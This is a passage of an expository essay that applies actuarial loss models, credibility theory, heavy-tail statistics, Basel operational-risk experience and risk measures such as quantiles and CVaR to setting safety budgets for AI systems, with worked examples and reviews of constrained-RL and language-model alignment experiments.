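f(1) = 0.2 × 0.449 = 0.090

f(2) = (0.2 × 0.090 + 0.6 × 0.449) / 2 = 0.144

f(3) = (0.2 × 0.144 + 0.6 × 0.090 + 0.9 × 0.449) / 3 = 0.162

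They add up to about 0.845, so the chance of a total above 3 is about 15.5%.

The recursion would be clumsy for A as a whole because it would start from e^(−10,000), which is too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic, and take a million steps to reach the first catastrophe. It's easier to split the losses first. A's minor harms are numerous and similar, so a normal curve with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 100 describes their total well. For the catastrophes, it's enough to list the probabilities of none (0.990), one (0.0099), and more than one (about 0.00005). *M4 Approximations for Compound Distributions* also suggests keeping the normal approximation for the small claims. A normal curve fitted to all of A's losses, with mean 20,000 and standard deviation 100,000, would give a 42% chance of a year with negative harm.

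### Credibility weighting

These calculations take the rates as known. In practice the rate of severe harm is the hardest figure to find, because a single system may never have had one. Actuaries deal with sparse records through credibility theory, which Mahler and Dean (2018), in *Credibility*, describe as a set of tools for dealing with randomness in the data behind a prediction. The estimate is a weighted average of a system's own record and the average for comparable systems:

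estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas (2026), in *On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models*, give the standard weight for a Poisson rate. If the group has an average rate m, the true rates within it have variance v, and the system has a record of n years, then

Z = n / (n + m/v)

Actuaries give a policyholder's own experience more weight when the record is long or the group is varied. The formula for this weight goes back to Hans Bühlmann, whose *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) connected credibility with Bayesian estimation.

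Suppose severe harms occur an average of 0.05 times a year across comparable AI systems, and the systems' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then m/v is 0.05/0.0025, or 20. After five years without a severe harm, a system has Z = 5/25 = 0.2, and its estimated rate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 a year. An estimate based only on its own record would be zero. For minor harms, suppose the group average is 10,000 a year with a standard deviation of 5,000. One year of data then gives Z of about 0.9996, so the developer can almost ignore data from the other systems.

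The difference between 0.2 and 0.9996 is a good practical reason to keep the two kinds of harm apart. It also shows how much the estimate for severe harm depends on the choice of comparison group. Insurers can compare many similar drivers, but nobody has a long record of severe harms from hundreds of similar AI systems. The size of losses is even harder to estimate. The usual credibility formula for average severity requires finite variances, so Arandjelović and colleagues don't use it for heavy-tailed catastrophe losses. They instead estimate a range of plausible shapes for the severity distribution.

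Updating frequency and severity separately can also give perverse results. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?*, show that under some standard models the answer to their title is yes. With one choice of settings, their formula for next year's expected loss, after t years with n claims that add up to s, is

(4 + n)/(4 + t) × (1 + s)/(1 + n)

If a customer reports one claim of 10 in the first year, the prediction is 5.5. If the customer reports a second claim of almost nothing, the prediction falls to 4.4, because the estimated frequency rises by 20% while the estimated average severity falls by a third.

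By the same arithmetic, an AI developer could make its system look safer by logging more trivial incidents. Park and colleagues rule this out with extra conditions, including that the hidden traits behind frequency and severity rise together. Modeling trivial and severe incidents separately also helps, because trivial incidents then can't lower the estimated size of severe ones.

### Models of losses from AI services

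Researchers began applying these methods to AI services in 2025 and 2026, but the losses they model are not all harms. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, treats subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and Claude Code as insurance policies. An event is a prompt or a session, its severity is what the provider spends on computing, and a usage cap K limits the cost of each user to

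min(K, X₁ + … + X_N)

The company that sells the subscription bears the loss, and a harmful answer costs it no more than a harmless one of the same length. Gomes's remarks on counts are still relevant to harm. A plain Poisson model rarely fits usage data, because many subscribers do nothing in a given period and others use the service in bursts.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. It multiplies about 3.2 million queries a year by three probabilities whose product is one in 10 million, then by a representative loss of about $32,000, to get around $10,000 a year. At that rate, a violation would occur roughly once every three years, so under a Poisson model about 73% of years would cost nothing. Possible losses range from about $300 to $3 million per violation. Using the low or high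 end instead of $32,000 would change the annual estimate to about $100 or $1 million. One of the three probabilities is a stand-in for a figure that nobody has measured.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) break down the frequency of AI-assisted crime further. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year and by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and estimate the damage from a successful attack separately. Experts judge how much a model's benchmark scores should change each factor, and a simulation combines their uncertain estimates into a distribution of total risk.

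*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an insurer's claims model. It covers agents that can delete databases or move money. For each task, the researchers use the agent's actions and the customer's assets to estimate the probability of a claim and the size of the loss if there is one. Charging one price per product gave an average pricing error of $17,700, and pricing each task separately reduced it to $569. The portfolio was synthetic, with losses generated by the researchers' own rules, so the result shows that customers differ under those rules, not that the dollar amounts are right. On 5,000 real coding runs, their risk score was only modestly better than guessing at identifying failures. It would rank a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

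Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the compound Poisson model to catastrophes caused by frontier AI. They point out that even this simple model needs a distribution of losses given a catastrophe, which nobody can specify without some idea of what could go wrong. They propose that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the wind direction, and asked the companies to estimate their losses.

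## What changes when a few losses dominate or many arrive together?

Even with a detailed set of scenarios, a developer must still decide how quickly the odds fall as losses get larger. If they fall slowly, a few enormous losses can make up much of the expected total, and the average is hard to estimate or does not exist. The compound Poisson model also assumes that harms occur independently. That assumption fails when every copy of an AI system shares a fault, which can cause a million minor harms at once that together amount to a catastrophe.

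### Heavy tails

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

where the tail exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. At α = 1.2, half of all losses are below 1.8, and the average is α/(α − 1), or 6. Only about 0.00025 of losses exceed 1,000, which is one in 4,000. But the share of the expected loss that comes from losses above x is x^(1−α), and for losses above 1,000 that is about 25%.

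If a developer records 1,000 losses from this distribution, there is a 78% chance that none exceeds 1,000. In that case they will average about 4.5, so a system with a budget of 5 per loss would probably appear to pass, although its true average is 6. The standard deviation doesn't help either, because E[X²] is infinite at any exponent of 2 or less, so the formula Var(S) = λE[X²] gives no usable figure.

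When the exponent α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. This follows from how much each tenfold range of losses (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) adds to the mean. At α = 1.2, each range adds 63% as much as the one before, so the total is finite. At α = 1, every range adds about 2.3 and the ranges never end, so the total is infinite. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

A limit on expected loss is meaningless when the expected loss is infinite. Any system that can cause losses with an infinite mean exceeds every limit, whether it causes one loss a year or a million, so a developer who halves the frequency gets no closer to meeting the limit. The average of the recorded losses is always finite, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer.

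Real losses have a ceiling, since a company can't lose more than it owns and an accident can't harm more people than exist. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean may then depend mostly on where the ceiling is. At α = 0.8, capping each loss at a million gives a mean of about 75, and capping it at a billion gives about 311. At α = 1.2, the same caps give means of 5.7 and 5.9.

Exponents this low occur in practice. *Operational VaR* (Böcker and Klüppelberg, 2005) cites Marco Moscadelli's analysis of banks' losses from causes such as fraud, errors and system failures. The estimated exponents ranged from about 0.7 to 1.7, so all of them imply an infinite variance and some imply an infinite mean.

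### The single big loss

Heavy tails make one calculation easier. For a large class of heavy-tailed distributions, which mathematicians call subexponential, a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss and not from many moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds a high level x is then approximately

P(S > x) ≈ λP(X > x)

where λ is the expected number of losses a year. By the splitting property, the right-hand side is the yearly rate of losses above x. When that rate is small, it is nearly equal to the chance of at least one such loss.

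With 100 losses a year and an exponent of 1.2, the chance of a total above 10,000 is about 100 × 10,000^(−1.2), or 0.16%. Böcker and Klüppelberg turned the formula around to find the total that a bank has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 it is

(λ / 0.001)^(1/α)

With 100 losses a year, this gives:

| Tail exponent α | Total with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded |
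|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 2,200 |
| 1.2 | about 14,700 |
| 1.0 | about 100,000 |
| 0.8 | about 1.8 million |

All four exponents are within the range that Moscadelli found. Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the answer almost sevenfold, while doubling the number of losses at 1.2 raises it by only 78%. Böcker and Klüppelberg point out that the formula leaves out the small losses and uses only the average frequency. Extra variation in the number of losses, which made small and large totals move together in the previous section's example, has almost no effect this far into the tail.

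By the same formula, ten times the use multiplies the 0.1% figure by about 7 if the exponent is 1.2 and by about 18 if it is 0.8. With an exponent of 0.8, the amount a developer would need to set aside for a very bad year grows faster than the system's use.

The approximation can fail badly for less extreme totals. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) tests it on an average of 100 losses a year from a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat lighter tail than the Pareto, and finds it less accurate than fitting a simple skewed curve to the total. The average total is about 739. The single-loss formula gives about a 5% chance of exceeding that average, but the true chance is several times higher because the formula leaves out the sum of the other losses. The formula works well for system A, where minor harms add only 10,000 units to a catastrophe of a million.

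### Fitting the tail above a threshold

Since only the tail matters for extreme totals, actuaries often fit it separately. They choose a high threshold u, discard the losses below it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which the others exceed it:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale. When the shape parameter ξ is positive, it is the reciprocal of the tail exponent, so a ξ of 1 or more means an infinite mean. A theorem in extreme value theory justifies using this formula. It shows that, for most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the formula, whatever the smaller losses look like. Böcker, in *Operational risk*, combined the formula with the single-loss approximation, so an analyst needs only the rate of losses above u and the two fitted parameters.

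The theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary losses that follow some other pattern distort the fit, while one that is too high leaves few losses to fit. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. Suppose an analyst has 100 of them and estimates ξ at 0.83, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2. The 95% range for the exponent then runs from about 0.84 to 2.1, so the 100 losses are not enough to establish whether the average is finite.

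In 2008 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, surveyed 42 banks that modelled these losses or planned to. According to its *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), 31% used a generalised Pareto distribution for the tail, and the threshold chosen for where the tail begins usually had a significant effect on the result.

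No threshold would work for A, because its log contains only minor harms and so has no tail to fit. The method needs moderately large losses to extrapolate from, as does forecasting rare failures of language models with extreme value theory.

### A shared defect

Suppose an AI booking system causes 10,000 wrongly cancelled bookings a year, each independently of the others. A second system almost never cancels a booking wrongly, but once a century, on average, a faulty update makes every copy of it do so at once, and a million customers lose their bookings. The expected harm is the same:

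0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units a year

If each event causes the same number of harms, the variance of the yearly total is the mean multiplied by that number:

| Harms per event | Events a year | Expected harm a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | about 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The disaster in the last row is as frequent and as large as A's catastrophe, but no single customer suffers more than a minor harm. A developer who graded outputs one at a time would find nothing severe, and a rule banning any output with a harm above 1 would permit every one of these outputs. Testing more copies wouldn't help, because copies with the same defect pass or fail together.

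If each customer loses only an hour, someone who agrees with Scanlon could fairly object that a million lost hours are still a million minor complaints, whether they come in one night or over a century. But if a million cancellations at once overwhelm the help desk, many customers will lose much more than an hour, and the two systems will no longer have the same expected harm.

Actuaries call an event that causes many losses together a common shock, and insurers have begun to worry that shared AI models could cause one. One way to account for such a shock is to count it as a single event and add up all the losses it causes. In its draft guidelines *Operational Risk* (2010), the Basel Committee asks banks to record losses from a common cause as a single loss, unless they model the connection between those losses in some other way. One of its examples is a programming error that affects many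 customers over a long period.

The guidelines also explain how a reporting threshold can hide such a loss. In their example, a bank records only losses of €10,000 or more. A natural disaster does €8,000 of damage at each of three branches, none of them reports it, and the total loss of €24,000 is never recorded. An AI incident database that accepts only serious incidents could likewise miss a million cancelled bookings.

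Grouping unrelated losses causes the opposite problem. In another of the Committee's examples, a bank with a threshold of €1,000 groups a year's minor thefts and damage into one entry of 1,000 cases totaling €50,000. One theft cost €1,049 and the other 999 cases cost €49 each, but because the average is €50, the bank concludes that no case exceeded the threshold. A developer who groups incidents by cause therefore still has to record the size of each one.

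### Contagion

Harms can also spread from one system to another. An AI agent that has picked up a malicious instruction might, for instance, pass it on to the agents it exchanges messages with. Gaigall and Weber (2026), in *Jointly Exchangeable Collective Risk Models*, extend the actuarial model to cover this. In one version, each of n members of a network fails on its own with probability p, and each failed member causes a loss at any other member with probability q. The expected number of losses is

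np + n(n − 1)pq

The first term is the ordinary frequency calculation, and the second adds the losses from contagion. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, a network of 1,000 agents has about 11 losses on average, and a network of 10,000 has about 1,010. Losses rise about 92-fold when the number of agents rises tenfold, so the loss rate per agent in a small trial would be far too low an estimate for the full network. Losses would grow more slowly if each agent dealt with only a fixed number of others.

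With q = 0, the model reduces to the classical one, in which losses grow in proportion to exposure. Gaigall and Weber also derive normal approximations for the total loss in large networks. The approximations require each loss to have finite variance, so they would not cover contagion among losses with a Pareto exponent of 1.2.

### When frequency and severity are linked

The basic model assumes that the number of losses is unrelated to their size. Suppose instead that half of the companies using an AI agent supervise it carefully and have one incident a year, which costs 1 unit. The other half are careless and have nine incidents a year that cost 11 units each. The average severity is 6 if each company counts equally. Averaging over all incidents instead gives 10, because careless companies account for nine-tenths of them.

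Blier-Wong (2026), in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, shows that this is a general problem. When frequency and severity are linked, pooled claims follow the distribution

F_Y(x) = Σ [n × P(N = n) / E[N]] × F(x, given N = n)

which weights each group of policies by its number of claims n. In a simulation of a million policies with a modest positive link between the number and size of claims, fitting the severity distribution to the pooled claims would overstate the mean severity by about 25%. More data doesn't remove the error, because a larger pool has the same imbalance. In real insurance portfolios, Blier-Wong notes, the link is typically negative, which would make pooled severities too low.

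A budget on average harm still works here, because the pooled average severity multiplied by the average number of claims gives the correct expected total. In the example, that is 10 × 5 = 50 units per company, which matches the average of the companies' actual totals, 1 and 99. Using the severity of 6 would have given 30. The error appears when an analyst uses the pooled severities as if they applied equally to every company. The model then underestimates how much the totals vary, so anyone who uses it to set a limit on bad years will rely on the wrong odds.

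### Banks' operational risk models

Banks tried for more than a decade, under regulation, to apply all of this to operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It became a regulatory concern after 1995, when a trader in Singapore hid losses that reached £625 million and bankrupted Barings, a British bank. Under Basel II, regulators required banks to hold capital against such losses and let a bank calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approved.

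The Committee later republished these rules as *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019). Each bank could choose its own distributions, but had to capture severe tail losses and meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year. Most banks modelled frequency and severity separately. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the approach. They therefore estimated a once-in-a-thousand-years total from a few years of data, which they had to supplement with other banks' losses and experts' scenarios. According to the rules, estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable when tails were heavy and losses few.

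Of the 42 banks in the 2008 survey, 93% used a Poisson distribution for the number of losses, but they chose many different distributions for severity. Some divided their losses into fewer than ten categories and others into more than 3,000. Twelve banks did not model dependence between categories. Fifteen used a Gaussian copula, a formula for joining separate distributions, which the Committee warned may understate the chance of several extreme losses occurring together. Experts' scenarios often had the largest direct influence on the result.

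### Why regulators removed the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed to withdraw the internal models, which it said were "unduly complex" and had produced excessive variability between banks and too little capital at some. The consultation page for *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

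The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision and gave further reasons. Capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses during the financial crisis, and losses such as misconduct fines were hard to predict with internal models. It also noted that banks using internal models of any kind have an incentive to minimise the estimates that set their minimum capital.

Earlier figures are consistent with that concern. According to the Committee's 2010 guidelines, the typical bank with an internal model held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 15% under the simplest standard formula. Yet banks with internal models reported more losses above €100,000, even relative to their size. The table of exponents above shows how much freedom banks had to choose convenient models, but these figures don't prove that they did, because better record-keeping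 may explain part of the difference in reported losses.

The banks' experience is a reason not to hold AI developers to worst-case losses they calculate themselves. It is weaker evidence against separating frequency from severity, because the banks struggled mainly to estimate an extreme total, which requires knowing the whole shape of the tail. A limit on how often harms exceed one stated size requires estimating only that frequency, although even that can be hard.

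The replacement took effect in the Basel standards in January 2023. The Committee's *Standardised approach* (2023) starts with a capital requirement based on a measure of the bank's income. For larger banks, it then adjusts that requirement up or down using a loss component, equal to 15 times the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. National supervisors can switch the adjustment off. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia as excluding loss history and Canada as including it.

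The 2016 draft had given large losses extra weight. A loss above €100 million counted 19 times in the loss component, one between €10 million and €100 million 14 times, and a smaller one 7 times. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose risks never changed, with about 1% of losses coming from a heavy-tailed distribution. In the simulation, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next simply because a large loss occurred. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) found that the draft formula didn't respond properly to changes in a bank's risk profile. It also generally gave more variable results across banks than models fitted to their loss data, even though comparability had been one of the main reasons for the change.

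The final version dropped the extra weights, so one loss of €100 million now counts the same as a thousand losses of €100,000. If its ten-year average were applied to the invented systems, A would usually look safer than B, even though A is more prone to catastrophe. B's loss component would be about 15 × 20,000, or 300,000 units. A has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, in which case its loss component would be 150,000. After a catastrophe, it would rise to 1.65 million.

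## Do constraints on the worst cases repair the single budget?

A developer can write a safety budget that limits a measure of the worst outcomes instead of average harm, much as bank regulators wanted banks to hold enough capital for a very bad year. Researchers have tried several such measures on simulated robots and language models.

### Quantiles and chance constraints

A chance constraint allows the total harm S to exceed the budget d with probability at most p:

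P(S > d) ≤ p

Engineers call the left-hand side the failure probability. Rockafellar and Royset (2015) point out in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness* that limiting it is the same as limiting a quantile. The 95% quantile is the smallest amount that S does not exceed in at least 95% of years, so a chance constraint with p = 5% holds exactly when the 95% quantile is no more than d.

The 95% quantile of annual harm is about 10,200 units for system A, 10,300 for C and 20,200 for B. A chance constraint with the old budget of 20,000 would therefore accept A and C and reject B, the only one of the three that never does severe harm. A catastrophe happens in about 1% of A's years, and the 95% quantile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of years are, so A's figure would be the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times larger. C passes narrowly because it does severe harm in 4.9%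 of years, just under the 5% cutoff. Its 96% quantile is about 210,000.

The result also depends on the accounting period. Over a decade, A has a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe, so the 95% quantile of its ten-year total jumps to about 1.1 million units. The same is true of the combined total if ten copies of A run for one year. A regulator who required a reserve equal to the 95% quantile for each copy separately would collect about 102,000 units, less than a tenth of the quantile for all ten together. Rockafellar and Royset consider this a defect because they want a measure of risk to be subadditive, meaning that the risk of a combined total should never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Quantiles can break that rule.

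A chance constraint makes sense when every overrun is about equally bad, as when a beam either holds or breaks, but it is a poor choice when some overruns are far worse than others.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the outcomes that the quantile ignores. If Q(q) is the quantile at probability q, the CVaR for the worst fraction p of outcomes is

CVaR = (1/p) × ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − p to 1

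All of A's catastrophic years fall within its worst 5%, and so do all of C's years with severe harm. Their CVaRs are therefore approximately

A: 10,000 + (0.01 × 1,000,000) / 0.05 = 210,000

C: 10,000 + (0.05 × 200,000) / 0.05 = 210,000

| System | Mean | 95% quantile | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 10,200 | 210,000 | 1,010,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 20,200 | 20,300 | 20,400 |
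| C | 20,000 | 10,300 | 210,000 | 235,000 |

A's catastrophe shows up clearly in the worst-5% CVaR. But A and C have the same mean and the same worst-5% CVaR, although A's catastrophe is five times as large and a fifth as frequent. CVaR averages the harm within the worst 5%, so a rare, large catastrophe can have the same CVaR as a smaller, more frequent one. The worst-1% CVaR distinguishes A from C, but not from a system that does 10 million units of harm once in a thousand years.

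A CVaR limit greatly reduces how much catastrophic risk a developer can add by cutting minor harms. When the developer of A halved its minor harms, the limit on average harm allowed the catastrophe rate to rise by 0.005 a year. A limit on the worst-5% CVaR would still allow a rise, but of only 0.00025, because it counts each unit of catastrophic harm 20 times.

Rockafellar and Royset explain the factor of 20 another way. The worst-5% CVaR equals the highest mean possible when each outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For A, that means a catastrophe rate of about 0.2 a year instead of 0.01. A developer who thinks the estimated rate could be too low by that much has a good reason to use this CVaR. But if the estimated rate is zero because no catastrophe has happened yet, multiplying it by 20 still gives zero.

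The unit of exposure also matters. Only 0.1% of A's tasks and 0.2% of B's do any harm. If the developer takes the worst 5% of tasks instead of the worst 5% of years, that group contains all the harmful tasks and many harmless ones, so the CVaR is 20 times the average harm per task, or 0.04 units for each of A, B and C. A CVaR limit on individual tasks or answers adds nothing to a limit on the average unless the chosen fraction is smaller than the share of tasks that do harm.

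### Spectral risk measures and dominance

CVaR gives full weight to the worst fraction of outcomes and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure can increase the weight gradually:

ρ = ∫ φ(q) Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

The weight φ(q) never falls as q rises, and its average is 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train language models with several other weights, including 3q². With that weight, A scores about 39,800, C about 38,700 and B about 20,100, so the measure only narrowly separates A from C. Since 3q² is at most 3, a very rare catastrophe can count for no more than three times its expected harm.

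Rockafellar and Royset connect these measures to dual utility theory, an alternative to expected utility theory. Both theories require someone to choose how much extra weight the worst harms get, but they apply that weight differently. In expected utility theory, a cautious decision maker exaggerates the badness of large harms, as the x^1.1 scale did earlier. In the dual theory, the decision maker keeps the severity of each harm unchanged and gives extra weight to the probabilities of the worst ones.

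Comparing systems by first-order stochastic dominance avoids that choice. One system dominates another if, for every amount x, its chance of doing more than x harm is no higher, and for some x it is lower. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, its risk curve never rises above the other's. The dominant system does at least as well on the mean, on CVaR at every level and on every other spectral measure.

Dominance can't rank A, B and C, because a dominant system must have a lower mean and theirs are equal. It is more useful for comparing a new version of a system with an old one. A rule that the new version must dominate the old would block any trade of fewer minor harms for more catastrophes, because any rise in the catastrophe rate violates the rule. That includes trades many people would accept, such as an update that eliminated every minor harm but made catastrophes very slightly more likely.

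### Worst episodes in simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested whether robots trained under an average budget also stay within it in their worst episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs, which gives the CVaR for the worst 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if that average is also 25 or less.

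They tested five standard algorithms on one navigation task and two algorithms on each of two other tasks. The algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names adjust a penalty weight during training.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
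| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the results is tail-safe. In eight of the nine rows the mean cost is also over budget, so those rows mostly show that training failed to meet its limit. Only CPO, the algorithm Achiam and colleagues introduced, is safe on average but not in the tail, and it hardly did the task. Tetteh and Fleming found a similar gap on a fourth navigation task, PointPush1, where SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, a worst-10% cost of 76 and a reward of zero.

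They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well, in 38 training runs:

- Feasibility gating pursues reward only in states from which the robot is predicted to be able to avoid violations.
- Budget as state tells the robot how much of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian sets the penalty weight from the costs of the ten most recent episodes, using their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
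- A quantile critic predicts the whole distribution of future costs for each action and penalises actions with a bad tail.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing the task and their reward fell towards zero, yet they remained unsafe. The worst-10% cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may be where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise only the dangerous behaviour.

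The results were very different for locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a worst-10% cost of 597. OQ-SAC, which combines a CVaR penalty with more optimistic exploration, reduced both to zero and kept most of the reward (2,868 compared with 3,255). It was tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

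The CVaR penalty doesn't seem to have made the difference. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean, the worst-10% cost on HalfCheetah was still zero and the reward was 2,948, although this version trained for twice as long. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe in a single run when they lowered its training budget from 25 to 10, but its reward fell to 1,693. So on these tasks, a strict enough limit on the average also fixed the worst episodes.

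Their explanation is that a runner can obey the speed limit and still do well. Every OQ-SAC episode they checked on HalfCheetah stayed within budget and earned a high reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward. The explanation is plausible, but every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

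They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within budget, but the worst-10% cost was 116. This policy would have satisfied a chance constraint that allowed overruns in one episode out of ten.

The costs in all these tasks are counts of violations, none graver than another. In an episode with a cost of 400, the robot spent much of its time in hazards or over the speed limit. The CVaR therefore measures how violations cluster, as when a shared defect cancels a million bookings at once. It doesn't measure the kind of severity that A's catastrophe has. The bad episodes were also common enough to learn from, since they were the worst tenth. The experiments don't show whether the same constraints could prevent something that happens in one episode out of 10,000.

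### A language model's whole cost distribution

Chittepu and colleagues apply dominance to language models in a method they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. It compares the costs of the model in training with those of a reference model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning. The constraint is

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q_ref and Q_new are the quantiles of the two models' costs, and κ is the required improvement. Multiplying the gap at each q by a weight w(q) makes some quantiles count for more, so the developer can emphasise the worst answers.

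This constraint is looser than true dominance because its left-hand side adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new model is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose the reference model has an average cost of 0 and κ is 10. A new model that lowers the cost by 12 over the best 95% of the distribution and raises it by 100 over the worst 5% would pass, because 0.95 × 12 is 11.4. Its average cost would be −6.4, so an ordinary limit of −10 on the average would have rejected it. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their constraint delivers the full improvement in the matching spectral measure if the new model is no worse at any quantile, and say that this condition is typically close to being met by the end of training.

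They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. They trained its reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines were the reference model and Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, with its average cost limited to −10. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, along with results on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts. For HarmBench, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two answers was less harmful.

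| Model | Rated safe | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, weight near the 90% quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR of worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weight 3q² | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so constraining the whole distribution wasn't enough by itself. The gains came from giving extra weight to the worst answers, but some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On HarmBench, the CVaR version won about 4 percentage points more often than it lost, but its win rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs. The 3q² version's lead is more convincing.

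Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst answers but raised the average cost, and the reward model scored its answers as less helpful. A developer who cares about both frequent and severe harms would have to track both the average cost and the cost of the worst answers.

The cost model rated 45% of the reference model's answers unsafe, so there were many bad answers to learn from. It's unclear whether any were catastrophic, because costs learned from comparisons don't measure severity, and neither does a CVaR computed from them.

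In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model to maximise the average reward of its worst answers to each prompt, for fractions of worst answers from 10% to 90%. The model receives the fraction as an extra input, so the user can choose it after training. In their safety test on a very small model, Pythia-70M, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of answers, a fraction not used in training. A model trained only for the worst 20% scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57.

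So the choice of fraction can change the worst answers considerably, but even the strictest setting covers the worst 10%. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a training batch with ten answers to that prompt has a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one.

### Learning from few catastrophes, or none

The problem is much worse for A, which has one catastrophe per billion tasks. A training run of 10 million tasks would have a 1% chance of containing a catastrophe. In the other 99% of such runs, any measure calculated directly from the recorded harms, including CVaR, would be the same as for a system that only ever did minor harm.

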